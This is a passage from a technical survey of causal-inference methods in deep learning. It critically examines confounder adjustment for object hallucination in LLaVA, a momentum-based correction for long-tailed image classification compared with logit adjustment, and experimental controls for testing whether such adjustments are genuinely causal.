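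They studied LLaVA, an open model in which a vision encoder turns the picture into features, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. For each object class, they averaged the internal features and plotted the averages. After the encoder, "dining table" was not especially close to the ten objects that most often accompany it. After the projector, the eleven classes formed a tight cluster, which persisted through the first half of the language model, weakened around layer 30 and reappeared in layer 40, the last. This locates where the association arises, but two averages being close does not by itself show that one object causes the model to mention the other.

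In their causal graph, visual and textual confounders affect both the language model's hidden state h and the next word W, which creates back-door paths from h to W. They build one dictionary of average visual features and one of average textual features, each with an entry per object class. They compute the averages from 5,000 samples, using a version of the model from early in training. Attention modules in the projector and the final layer of the language model then add a weighted sum of the entries to the existing features.

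Hu and colleagues present this sum as an approximation to the average under fixed weights P(z), but P(z) does not appear in the final calculation. The only weights are those that attention computes from the current input, and they consider it an advantage that the context term changes with the input. The mediator reply does not apply here, because it depends on keeping a fixed P(c) outside the mediator.

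The table compares each original model with its modified version. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set, from the most common objects in another, and from objects that often accompany those in the picture in the adversarial set. Higher POPE scores are better. The last column gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

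| Model | POPE, random | POPE, common | POPE, adversarial | Captions with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 71.70 → 72.72 | 67.15 → 67.92 | 67.21 → 67.48 | 33.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 78.60 → 79.54 | 74.09 → 75.21 | 70.07 → 70.81 | 30.3 → 28.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 87.34 → 88.18 | 86.13 → 86.65 | 84.21 → 84.55 | 52.1 → 51.4 |

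All the scores improved, mostly by about a point or less on POPE and by up to 2.1 points on captions. The captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects present, so the models did not reduce errors simply by naming fewer things. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 13-billion-parameter model's 22.6% rise on MME, a test of visual perception, from 711 to 872. The other two models' scores rose by 6.0% and 0.9%.

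Part of the improvement may come from changes to the training settings. For the two older models, Hu and colleagues doubled the number of examples per training step and halved the learning rate in the first phase, to accommodate the additional parameters. They kept the default settings for LLaVA-1.5, whose captions improved least.

The adversarial questions test the causal explanation most directly, because they ask about objects that usually appear together. If the modules removed the influence of such pairings, gains should be largest on these questions. But for all three models, the adversarial set showed the smallest gain of the three question sets.

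## Long-tailed classification and momentum as a confounder

Tang and colleagues adjust for momentum as a confounder. Momentum is the part of each training step that carries over from earlier steps, and they argue that it biases a network's predictions when a few classes supply most of the training images. Unlike the context that the confounder dictionaries represent, which is at least partly visible in photographs, momentum does not appear in any photograph.

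The main test uses ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 1,000 classes and about 116,000 training images. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has five. Researchers call a class many-shot if it has more than 100 training images, few-shot if it has fewer than 20, and medium-shot otherwise. The test set is balanced, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. An ordinary network correctly classifies 66.1% of the many-shot test images and 8.9% of the few-shot ones.

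Collecting more photographs does not always correct the imbalance between rare and common classes. Most pictures of a remote control also show a sofa or a television, so adding examples of the rare object also adds examples of common ones.

### The momentum graph

A network learns by changing its weights θ a little after each batch of images. The gradient g is the direction in which the error on the batch increases fastest, so the simplest optimiser moves the weights the opposite way. Momentum adds a running total v of past gradients:

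v_t = μ·v_{t−1} + g_t
θ_t = θ_{t−1} − r·v_t

Here r is the learning rate and μ, usually 0.9, is the fraction of the old total kept at each step. A gradient from seven steps ago therefore counts slightly less than half as much as the current one. Including past gradients smooths out the jumps that individual batches would cause.

The causal graph has four variables. M is the momentum at the end of training, which depends on the initial weights and the order of the batches. X is the feature vector that the network computes for an image, D is the part of X that points in the "head direction", and Y is the set of class scores. The arrows are M → X, M → D, X → D, D → Y and X → Y.

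Tang and colleagues justify M → X by noting that momentum helped set the weights that compute the features. They justify M → D by arguing that images from the large "head" classes dominate the running total and vary less than those from the many small "tail" classes, so the total settles on a direction that favours the head. The back-door path X ← M → D → Y could then lead the network to assign a tail image to a head class.

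D is also a mediator on the path X → D → Y, which they consider partly useful. For example, a rare object that resembles televisions and sofas is more likely to be a remote control than a car.

To compute D, they keep a moving average of the features during training:

x̄_t = μ·x̄_{t−1} + x_t
d̂ = x̄_T / ‖x̄_T‖

where T is the last step. Any feature vector then splits into x = ẍ + d, where d = ‖x‖ cos(x, d̂)·d̂ lies along the head direction and ẍ is at right angles to it. This calculation does not use the class sizes. In a balanced dataset d̂ still exists, but it should be about equally close to every class.

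It is an assumption that d̂, which averages features, captures the effect of momentum, which averages gradients. One could compute d̂ just as easily for a network trained without momentum.

### A normalised classifier presented as back-door adjustment

M has infinitely many possible values, so Tang and colleagues cannot sum over them. They start from the version of the adjustment formula that divides by P(x | m) and argue that a finite dataset supplies only one image and label for each value m. They then replace the sum with an average over K equal groups of features, which they describe as finer sampling. The score for class i is

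s_i = (τ/K) Σ_k w_iᵏ·xᵏ / ((‖w_iᵏ‖ + γ)‖xᵏ‖),

where w_i is the weight vector of the class, k runs over the groups, and τ and γ are constants. On ImageNet-LT they use K = 2, τ = 16 and γ = 1/32.

In an ordinary classifier trained with momentum, the head classes tend to have longer weight vectors, which can raise their scores for any image. Dividing by the lengths reduces this effect. With K = 1 and γ = 0, the formula becomes the cosine classifier from few-shot learning.

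The connection to back-door adjustment is weak. The denominator is meant to represent P(x | m), the probability of a feature vector given the momentum, but it consists only of vector lengths and a constant. The momentum variable M does not appear in the final formula, and two groups of features from the same network do not represent two values of momentum.

### Subtracting the head direction

This classifier retains the mediated path X → D → Y. At prediction time, Tang and colleagues remove it by calculating the total direct effect, which is the prediction for an image minus the prediction for a null input, with D held at the value the real image gave it. They compare this to a drug trial. A pill without the active ingredient shows how much of the recovery is a placebo effect, and subtracting that leaves the effect of the drug. Here the null input has ẍ = 0 but keeps d, so its score comes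 only from the head direction. The final score is

TDE_i = (τ/K) Σ_k [ w_iᵏ·xᵏ / ((‖w_iᵏ‖ + γ)‖xᵏ‖) − α cos(xᵏ, d̂ᵏ) w_iᵏ·d̂ᵏ / (‖w_iᵏ‖ + γ) ],

where α sets the strength of the subtraction.

A small example uses K = 1, τ = 1, γ = 0 and two-dimensional features. Suppose that a tail image has the feature vector x = (0.95, 0.31), whose length is almost exactly 1. The head direction is (1, 0), the head class has weights (1, 0), and the tail class has weights (0.6, 0.8). Before the subtraction, the scores are

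head: 0.95 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.95
tail: 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82,

so the network chooses the head class. The cosine between x and the head direction is 0.95. With α = 1, the scores become

head: 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 = 0
tail: 0.82 − 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

and the tail class wins.

The same subtraction can harm a head image. An image with features (1, 0) matches the head class perfectly and has initial scores of 1 and 0.6. The subtraction reduces both scores to 0, so the network can no longer tell the classes apart. This is an extreme case, because the head direction in a real network averages over many classes and does not match any single class's weights.

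With one feature group, the subtraction amounts to replacing x with x − αd in the numerator. For α = 1 this leaves ẍ, the part of the feature at right angles to the head direction. Tang and colleagues use α = 3 on ImageNet-LT, which gives ẍ − 2d. The head component is then reversed and twice as large, so the classifier penalises similarity to the head. In the example, the perfect head image would score −2 for the head class and −1.2 for the tail class, so the network would misclassify it. Only α = 1 matches the definition of the total direct effect. They use α = 1 for the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and α = 1.5 for the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

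### Exempting the background class

Object detectors propose many regions of an image and need a "background" class for those that contain no object of interest. Background is rightly the largest class in training, because most regions are background. Subtracting the head direction would make the detector detect objects where there are none.

Tang and colleagues therefore leave the background probability p₀ as it was before the subtraction and use the new probabilities q only to divide the remainder among the objects:

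background: p₀
object i: (1 − p₀)·q_i / (1 − q₀).

Suppose that a region has p₀ = 0.7 before the subtraction and that the probabilities after it are 0.2 for background, 0.6 for a remote control and 0.2 for a sofa. The final probabilities are 0.7, 0.225 and 0.075. The subtraction raises the remote control's probability relative to the sofa's, but the region is still classified as background.

This rule matters a great deal on LVIS, a dataset with over 1,200 object classes in which networks must outline each object. The score is average precision (AP), which rewards finding objects and outlining them accurately without false alarms. On version 0.5, the subtraction raised AP from 25.7 to 28.4 with the exemption but lowered AP to 23.4 without it.

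### Re-balancing as another kind of direct effect

The usual remedy for a long tail is to re-balance the classes during training. Re-sampling draws images from rare classes more often, while re-weighting multiplies the error on them by a larger number. Both are physical interventions on training, but they have drawbacks. Re-sampling can show the network the same few photographs hundreds of times, so the network may memorise them. Re-weighting may have little effect on a network that can fit every training image, since a solution without errors is best whatever the weights.

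Two-stage methods avoid some of this damage. They learn features from the original, unbalanced images, freeze them, and retrain only the final classifier on balanced samples. The best of these reached 49.9% on ImageNet-LT, compared with 45.0% for ordinary training. Freezing the features seems important. OLTR, a two-stage method that kept adjusting them, scored 41.9%, while a version that froze them scored 48.7%.

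Tang and colleagues interpret all these methods as direct effects of X on Y that differ in how they treat D. Here Y_i(x, d) is the score of class i given features x and head projection d, x₀ is a null input, and d₀ is a fixed projection that favours no class.

| Method | Direct effect | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Re-balancing in one stage | Controlled | Y_i(x, d₀) − Y_i(x₀, d₀) |
| Re-balancing in a second stage | Natural | Y_i(x, d₀) − Y_i(x₀, d₀), with features learned from unbalanced data |
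| Subtracting the head direction | Total | Y_i(x, d) − Y_i(x₀, d) |

On this reading, one-stage re-balancing damages the features because it fixes D while the network is still learning them. The two-stage methods learn natural features first but then discard D completely. Tang and colleagues claim that the total direct effect improves on both by keeping D as a baseline. They say that once the baseline accounts for a warthog's resemblance to a pig, the network can use the tusks to distinguish them.

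For a linear score, however, the baseline makes no difference. If Y_i(x, d) = w_i·(ẍ + d), then

w_i·(ẍ + d₀) − w_i·d₀ = w_i·ẍ
w_i·(ẍ + d) − w_i·d = w_i·ẍ.

The three direct effects are equal, and D cancels whether we keep it or fix it. The normalised score is also linear in x apart from the division by ‖x‖, which scales every class's score equally when there is one feature group. The resemblance between warthogs and pigs may help the network while it learns its features, but subtracting with α = 1 removes it.

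Tang and colleagues agree in their appendix that the natural and total effects should in theory be identical for long-tailed classification. They see two practical advantages in their own method, which needs no second training stage with known class sizes and can handle networks in which features interact nonlinearly.

### Where the gains come from

The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet-LT test set, in per cent. All the networks have the same ResNeXt-50 design.

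| Version | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Cosine classifier | 67.3 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| De-confounded training | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Cosine classifier with subtraction | 61.8 | 47.1 | 30.4 | 50.5 |
| De-confounded training with subtraction | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Best two-stage method | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

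The full method gains 6.8 points over the linear classifier. The cosine classifier accounts for 2.6 of these and the subtraction for 3.2. De-confounded training, as Tang and colleagues call it, adds 1.0 point to the cosine classifier. Half of that comes from using two feature groups, because a cosine classifier with two groups scores 48.1%. The only remaining difference between that classifier and de-confounded training is the constant γ, which therefore adds about half a point.

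The subtraction raises few-shot accuracy from 14.7% to 31.6% but lowers many-shot accuracy from 67.9% to 62.7%. α controls this trade-off. On the validation images, raising α from 2.5 to 3.5 increased few-shot accuracy from 29.4% to 36.0% and reduced many-shot accuracy from 66.2% to 62.5%, while overall accuracy stayed between 52.9% and 53.3%. The validation set is balanced, so choosing α on it tunes the method to a balanced test set. The method therefore uses information about the class balance of the test set, even though it does not use the class sizes directly.

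In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, experimenters can control the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. BBN is an earlier method that gradually shifts from ordinary to balanced sampling. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | BBN | De-confounded training | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
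| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 59.6 |

In every row, de-confounded training alone did worse than BBN and the full method did better. The subtraction helped most when class sizes were very unequal. This fits the momentum account, but any method that corrects for class size should show the same pattern.

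The figures are AP on LVIS version 0.5, where a class is rare if it appears in fewer than 10 training images and frequent if it appears in more than 100. The comparison includes EQL, the re-weighting method behind the winning entry in the 2019 LVIS challenge.

| Version | All classes | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 22.6 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 30.2 |
| EQL | 24.9 | 10.3 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
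| De-confounded training | 25.7 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| With subtraction | 28.4 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 |

Here the subtraction lowered the score for frequent classes by only 0.6 points and nearly doubled the score for rare ones. On version 1.0, the full method raised AP from 21.8 to 27.1, and the score for frequent classes was slightly higher than with the linear classifier. The method clearly works on these datasets, but it remains to be shown whether momentum contributes to the improvement.

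### Testing the role of momentum

Back-door adjustment for momentum (M) would compare images with different features but the same value of M. Tang and colleagues assume that each value of M comes with a single image and label, which rules out this comparison. A trained network also has only one final momentum, so M, like pre-trained knowledge in few-shot learning, does not vary between images. To study M as a cause, researchers would have to train several networks with different momentum.

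An example in the appendix is meant to show how momentum favours the head. Each image of class A has the gradient (1, 1), and each image of class B has (−1, 1). With 50 images of each, the average gradient is (0, 1), which serves both classes equally. With 99 images of A and one of B, the average is

(99 × (1, 1) + (−1, 1)) / 100 = (0.98, 1),

which is close to the gradient of A.

But this gradient is an ordinary average, computed without momentum. Its dot product with an image's own gradient measures how much a small step against the average gradient helps that image. This is 0.98 + 1 = 1.98 for an image of A and −0.98 + 1 = 0.02 for an image of B, so A benefits 99 times as much. If the same average gradient recurs at every step, momentum with μ = 0.9 eventually multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, giving (9.8, 10), which makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction.

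Momentum also doesn't increase head images' share of the total weight update. At a constant learning rate, each gradient moves the weights by r·g at first, then by 0.9r·g, then by 0.81r·g, and so on, for a total of about 10r·g, whether the image came from the head or the tail. Momentum could still affect the classes differently by changing training's path, but showing that requires an experiment.

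Tang and colleagues varied μ, plotted the relative change in accuracy compared with μ = 0.98, and found that few-shot classes were more sensitive to momentum than the others. This is a physical intervention on training and the most direct evidence they offer. However, relative change exaggerates changes from a low baseline, since one percentage point is 11% of the linear classifier's few-shot accuracy but only 1.5% of its many-shot accuracy. Changing μ also changes the effective step size, r/(1 − μ), which is 50r at μ = 0.98 and 10r at μ = 0.9. They don't mention adjusting the learning rate r to compensate, and without that adjustment the experiment mixes the effect of momentum with that of taking smaller steps.

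Their plots show that feature and weight lengths differ between head and tail classes after training with μ = 0.9. They do not establish whether momentum causes the difference, because they include no network trained without it. Kaddour and colleagues nevertheless repeat the momentum graph in their survey without questioning it.

Later research found that a long tail causes trouble even without momentum. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, studied plain gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set. With 60 majority images for every minority image, the network quickly learned to recognise the majority class, while its accuracy on the minority class fell to zero. They explain this by comparing the gradients of the two classes. A small step reduces the minority class's error only if

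1 + C·cos φ > 0,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients and C is the length of the majority gradient divided by that of the minority gradient. If C = 60 and cos φ = −0.5, the left side is −29, so the step makes the minority class worse.

Francazi and colleagues then rescaled the two gradients to the same length, which removed the initial fall in minority accuracy. With small random batches, rescaling was not enough, because a batch contains so few minority images that their average gradient points in an unreliable direction. Class size therefore affects both the relative length of the gradients and the reliability of their direction, and neither effect requires momentum.

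Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared optimisers with and without momentum in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. In one image test, they added about 10,000 new classes of five pictures each to the handwritten digits of MNIST, by copying digits and placing a barcode in the corner. The ten original classes and the new classes then each made up half of the pictures. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, learned both groups.

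The comparison with and without momentum used the last layer of a small language network, trained with each possible next word as a class. Momentum helped, but changing the direction of the update had more influence on the gap between common and rare words. An optimiser that used only the sign of each gradient component, ignoring its size, performed about as well as Adam.

A simplified model from the same paper shows why. Suppose each class has one weight to learn, and let π be the share of images in that class. Without momentum, the weight's distance from its best value after t steps is (1 − rπ)ᵗ times the initial distance. With r = 1 and two classes with shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the head class's weight has essentially reached its best value after 100 steps, while the tail class's weight still has 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the distance to go. Adding momentum with μ = 0.9 brings both distances below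 1% of their initial values, so momentum helps the tail class catch up in this model.

The model is far simpler than an image classifier, and Kunstner and colleagues measured performance on the training data, whereas the momentum claim concerns new images. *Attentional-Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) provides some evidence from test images. It introduces an optimiser that also re-weights examples, and reports that adding momentum improved test accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. This comparison could hide some harm to the tail, because the optimiser already corrects for imbalance and the results do not separate head from tail classes.

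The most useful test would be to repeat the ImageNet-LT experiment without momentum, which none of these studies does. An experimenter could train one set of networks with μ = 0.9 and another with μ = 0, tune the learning rate for each, and apply the subtraction to both. If the subtraction raised few-shot accuracy as much without momentum as with it, it would have to be correcting something other than an effect of momentum.

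### Correcting for class frequency

The obvious alternative is that the network has learned how common each class is. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derive a correction from this idea without a causal graph. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x satisfies

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) P(y).

A network trained on long-tailed data learns P(y | x), including the class frequency P(y). If a balanced test makes all classes equally common but leaves the appearance of each class, P(x | y), unchanged, the best prediction is the class with the largest

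P_bal(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / P(y).

Network scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so division becomes subtraction:

adjusted score = f_y(x) − τ ln P(y).

This is logit adjustment ("logit" is another word for score). The constant τ, unrelated to the τ in the normalised classifier, is 1 in theory. Other values can help because networks' output probabilities are often too high or too low.

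If one class has 99% of the training images and another has 1%, a network might give an image probabilities of 0.9 for the common class and 0.1 for the rare one. Dividing by the class frequencies gives 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, which normalise to about 0.08 and 0.92. The network gave the rare class ten times its base rate, which is strong evidence for that class.

Logit adjustment and re-sampling aim at the same intervention, making every class equally common while keeping the pictures in each class the same. Re-sampling performs this intervention on the training set, whereas logit adjustment computes its result. Neither adds information about what rare objects look like.

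Menon and colleagues also apply the adjustment during training. They add τ ln P(y) to the scores when they calculate the loss and leave it out when the network makes predictions. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with that of the momentum method. The CIFAR datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Menon and colleagues) | 72.8 | 38.4 | 46.9 |
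| Logit adjustment after training, best τ | 80.9 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Logit adjustment during training, τ = 1 | 77.7 | 43.9 | 51.1 |
| Momentum method (Tang and colleagues) | 80.6 | 44.1 | 51.8 |

The momentum method is slightly ahead on two datasets and slightly behind on the other. The comparison is approximate, because the training schedules differ on CIFAR and the network designs differ on ImageNet-LT. But a correction that does not account for momentum achieves nearly the same results.

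The two corrections are also similar in form. For one feature group, the momentum method subtracts

α cos(x, d̂) · w_i·d̂ / (‖w_i‖ + γ)

from the score of class i, up to the scale τ. If the cosine were the same for every image, this would be a fixed amount for each class, just like τ ln P(y). The amount is likely to be larger for head classes, because d̂ is an average of training features and most of those come from head images. What distinguishes the momentum method is that the amount also depends on how closely the image matches the head direction. Replacing the cosine with its average over all images would show whether this dependence helps.

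*Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) lists the momentum method among methods that correct a bias by shifting scores after training. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes such score adjustments as mutually exclusive and recommends using just one that works well.

Using two corrections together can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested re-sampling and logit adjustment on CIFAR-100, each combined with the paper's own method for varying the backgrounds of training images. Overall accuracy was 45.8% with re-sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Using both gave the highest few-shot accuracy, 31.4%, but many-shot accuracy was only 48.7%, compared with 62.4% for logit adjustment alone.

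Menon and colleagues also found that a common sign of head bias depends on the optimiser. When they trained with momentum, weight vectors were longer for common classes, as Tang and colleagues had observed. With Adam, the lengths were unrelated to class size or were even longer for rare classes, but the average error across classes was similar. Adam also keeps a moving average of gradients, and Tang and colleagues include it in their account of momentum. Momentum therefore does not necessarily produce longer weight vectors for common classes, and removing this difference in length does not by itself cure the bias.

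Logit adjustment assumes that the network's scores match the true probabilities in the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. It also assumes that each class looks the same in training and testing. This is true of the photographs if the same process produced both sets, but it may not be true of the features that a network has learned. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes how this assumption fails when someone retrains all the weights of a large pre-trained network. The training images of each tail class end up close together in feature space, while new images of the same class remain spread out. Adjusting for class frequency is then not enough to correct the scores.

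### Results since the momentum paper

Accuracy on ImageNet-LT has continued to rise. *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) compares methods on ResNet-50, which differs slightly in design from ResNeXt-50. Ordinary training scored 44.5%, logit adjustment 51.1%, and a two-stage method 51.7%. The paper's method, which spreads out the features of tail classes by adding random noise to the scores during training, reached 55.1%.

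*Prior2Posterior* (2024) observes that the class frequencies a network has effectively learned may differ from those in its training set. It estimates the learned frequencies by averaging the network's predictions over many images, then divides each prediction by this average instead of by the class counts. Suppose a network trained with logit adjustment still gives one of 100 classes an average probability of 2% on balanced images. The correct average is 1%, so the method halves the probability of that class before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

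The correction improved every method in the comparison, though usually by less than half a point on ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Original accuracy (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cRT, a two-stage method | 49.63 | 50.09 |
| RIDE, which combines several classifiers | 55.69 | 55.96 |
| GLMC, which trains on mixed images | 56.29 | 57.77 |
| BCL, which groups features by class | 57.78 | 58.10 |

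The highest figure, from December 2024, is 6.3 points above the momentum method's 51.8%, and none of the four methods relies on a causal graph. Differences in training length and image augmentation may explain part of the gap.

These scores all come from balanced tests, which suit uses such as a wildlife survey that may need to recognise rare species as reliably as common ones. If an application sees classes in the same proportions as the training set, subtracting the frequencies the network has learned would lower its accuracy. If the proportions are different but known, the same formula applies, with P(y | x) multiplied by each class's new frequency and divided by its old one. The momentum method has no equivalent setting for known class frequencies, so its user would have to tune α on images collected in the new proportions.

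## Testing whether an adjustment or explanation is causal

The momentum method raised accuracy on rare classes, but so did corrections unrelated to momentum, so accuracy alone is not enough to show that a method works for the causal reason its designers give. Stronger evidence comes from testing the method on data whose causes the experimenter chose, and from comparing it with control versions without its causal component.

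### Coloured digits

An experimenter who colours digits knows exactly how much colour can help a classifier. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, labelled the MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. In the training set, 98% of the pictures followed the rule that label 0 is green and label 1 is red. In six test sets, the share that followed the rule was 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A classifier that used only colour would have exactly those accuracies, while one that used only shape would score about the same on all six.

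The method leaves the network alone and corrects its features:

1. Train an ordinary network and record the 16 numbers in its last hidden layer for every picture.
2. On the training pictures, fit a regression x = μ + β_Y·y + β_C·c + w for each feature x, where y is the label, c is the colour and w is the remainder.
3. Subtract β_C·c from the feature in both training and test pictures.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on the corrected features and use it for the predictions.

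Suppose that μ = 0, β_Y = 1 and β_C = 3, with c = 1 for red and 0 for green. If we ignore the remainder, a red digit with label 1 has the value 4 and a green one has the value 1. After the subtraction, both have the value 1. A linear regression is reasonable here because the network's last step is a linear classifier, so training pushes the features towards a linear relation with the labels. The correction needs the colour of every test picture but not its label.

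Across 100 repetitions with new colourings, the uncorrected network lost accuracy as fewer test digits followed the rule. The corrected features gave high accuracy on all six sets, but the uncorrected network did better when the test colours followed the rule as often, or nearly as often, as in training. We should expect a method that removes colour to do worse on those sets, because colour predicts the label in them.

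Chaibub Neto also trained networks on a balanced set with equal numbers of every combination of label and colour. These did better than the uncorrected network but still lost accuracy under the stronger shifts. Chaibub Neto's explanation is that colour still affects the features of the test pictures, even when the classifier learned its weights from balanced data. A shortage of examples may also have contributed. The original training set had only 600 pictures of each rare combination, and balancing added 24 rotated copies of each picture. In the last test set, 90% of the pictures showed those combinations.

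Another check, which needs no shifted test set, is to measure the partial correlation between the predictions and colour, controlling for the digit's label. If the predictions no longer depend on colour, this correlation should be zero. It was close to zero with the correction and far from zero without it, though it detects only linear dependence.

Colour was strictly a mediator between label and picture in this experiment, not a confounder, because the program chose each digit's colour from its label. Chaibub Neto acknowledges this and notes that the subtraction is the same for a mediator as for a confounder. The experiment therefore shows that the method removes the influence of a recorded variable, but not that anyone has identified a confounder correctly.

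### Paired digits

*High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck, 2023) tested back-door adjustment with whole images as cause, outcome and confounder. The confounder Z is a picture of a random digit, the cause X is a picture of the next digit, and the outcome Y shows the two side by side. The training data therefore contain "34" and "89" but never "39". Setting X to a picture of a 9 breaks its link with Z, so the first digit can be anything. If all ten digits are equally common, "39" should have a probability of 0.1 under do(X = 9), whereas its probability given X = 9 is zero.

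The method uses three models: p(z) for the confounder, p(y | x, z) for the outcome, and an encoder q(z | x, y) that guesses which confounder belongs to a given cause and outcome. The encoder is necessary because a randomly drawn Z almost never fits a particular Y. Together the models give a lower bound:

log p(y | do(x)) ≥ E_q[log p(z) + log p(y | x, z) − log q(z | x, y)].

Israel and colleagues train the three models separately, then adjust only the encoder to raise the bound. When they trained all three together on the bound, the method estimated p(y | x) instead of p(y | do(x)), because p(z) no longer had to match the recorded confounders. The dictionary methods that train on an averaged prediction run a similar risk.

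The adjusted model generally gave non-consecutive pairs a higher probability than a model of p(y | x) did, and consecutive pairs a lower one. Both differences are in the right direction, but Israel and colleagues treat the result as qualitative and don't compare it with correct probabilities. The test also violates positivity, since no training example has a 3 followed by a 9. The adjusted model can handle this pair only if its network for p(y | x, z) has learned to copy both pictures into the outcome, whatever they show, and few relations between real images are as easy to extrapolate as copying.

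For a numerical test, they simulated linear data in 15 dimensions, where a formula gives the exact answer. The average error in log-likelihood was 5.58 before the encoder's final training and 1.89 after it. An error of 1.89 means the likelihood is still wrong by a factor of about 6.6. When they drew the confounder from a wider range than in training, the error was 11.74 before the final training and 7.51 after it.

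The experimenters also added artificial tumours to chest X-rays, on the left or right with equal probability. A simulated doctor treated the correct side 60% of the time, and treatment removed the tumour in half of those cases and in none of the others. Changing the doctor's accuracy in the test data hardly affected the model's likelihood score, as they had predicted. But the score covers every pixel and the tumour is small, so the score might have barely changed anyway.

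Counting recoveries would be a sharper test. Among patients treated on the left, 60% have a tumour there and half of those recover, so the recovery rate is 30%. If the doctor treated everyone on the left, only half would have a tumour there, and the recovery rate would be 25%. A few thousand outcomes sampled from the model would show which rate it had learned.

### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

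Stable accuracy on the six coloured test sets is good evidence that the corrected classifier no longer relies on colour, but much weaker evidence for any particular explanation of how the method achieved this. Averaging the red and green channels of each picture would make red and green digits look identical, and a classifier trained on the averaged pictures should be just as stable without a causal graph.

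Gains on photographs have more possible explanations, because nobody knows everything that differs between the training and test sets. A network may do better on new backgrounds because it ignores backgrounds, because it handles blur better, because it trained for longer, or because someone chose its settings on similar pictures. Most of the gain that Mao and colleagues reported came from extra augmentation, and part of the momentum method's gain came from a cosine classifier. In their survey of trustworthy machine learning, Liu and colleagues observe that researchers have favoured techniques for their benchmark scores whether or not the learned features were causal.

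A method that only removes a misleading clue should lose some accuracy where the clue still works, as happened with the coloured digits. CaaM, the method with learned splits, also gained accuracy on the familiar pictures of ImageNet-9. That gain is useful in practice, but it suggests that part of the method's benefit is unrelated to confounding.

### Controls that keep the architecture

A control version of a method keeps the network and training schedule and changes only the part that is supposed to have causal meaning.

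| Control | Change | Possible source of the gain under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Replace the entries with random vectors of the same size | Content of the entries |
| Shuffled weights | Exchange the frequencies P(z) between entries | Weighting by frequency |
| Random strata | Assign training images to strata at random | Grouping by context |
| Equal parameters | Replace the adjustment term with an ordinary layer of the same size | Anything beyond extra capacity |
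| Unconfounded data | Train with and without the adjustment where context and label are unrelated | Removal of confounding |

If changing the dictionary, weights, strata or adjustment term leaves the full gain intact, the changed part did not produce it. A gain of the usual size on unconfounded data would also count against the causal explanation, because such data has no confounding to remove. The experimenter should tune each version equally and train it several times, since many reported gains are only a point or two.

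Random dictionaries have done worse than real ones in several studies, including the captioning experiments of Wang and colleagues. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) added a dictionary of average backgrounds to networks that judge a person's emotion from a photograph, and found that random entries hurt performance. A later paper on the same module, *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024), found that random entries lowered the scores of two networks by an average of 3.56% and 3.84% across three datasets. Entries from a network trained to recognise scenes also worked better than those from one trained to recognise objects.

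These results show that the dictionary's content matters, so extra parameters can't explain the whole gain. But they don't show that the entries act as strata, since a network may use them to recognise a photograph's setting instead of adjusting for it. Shuffling the weights would test the adjustment formula more directly.

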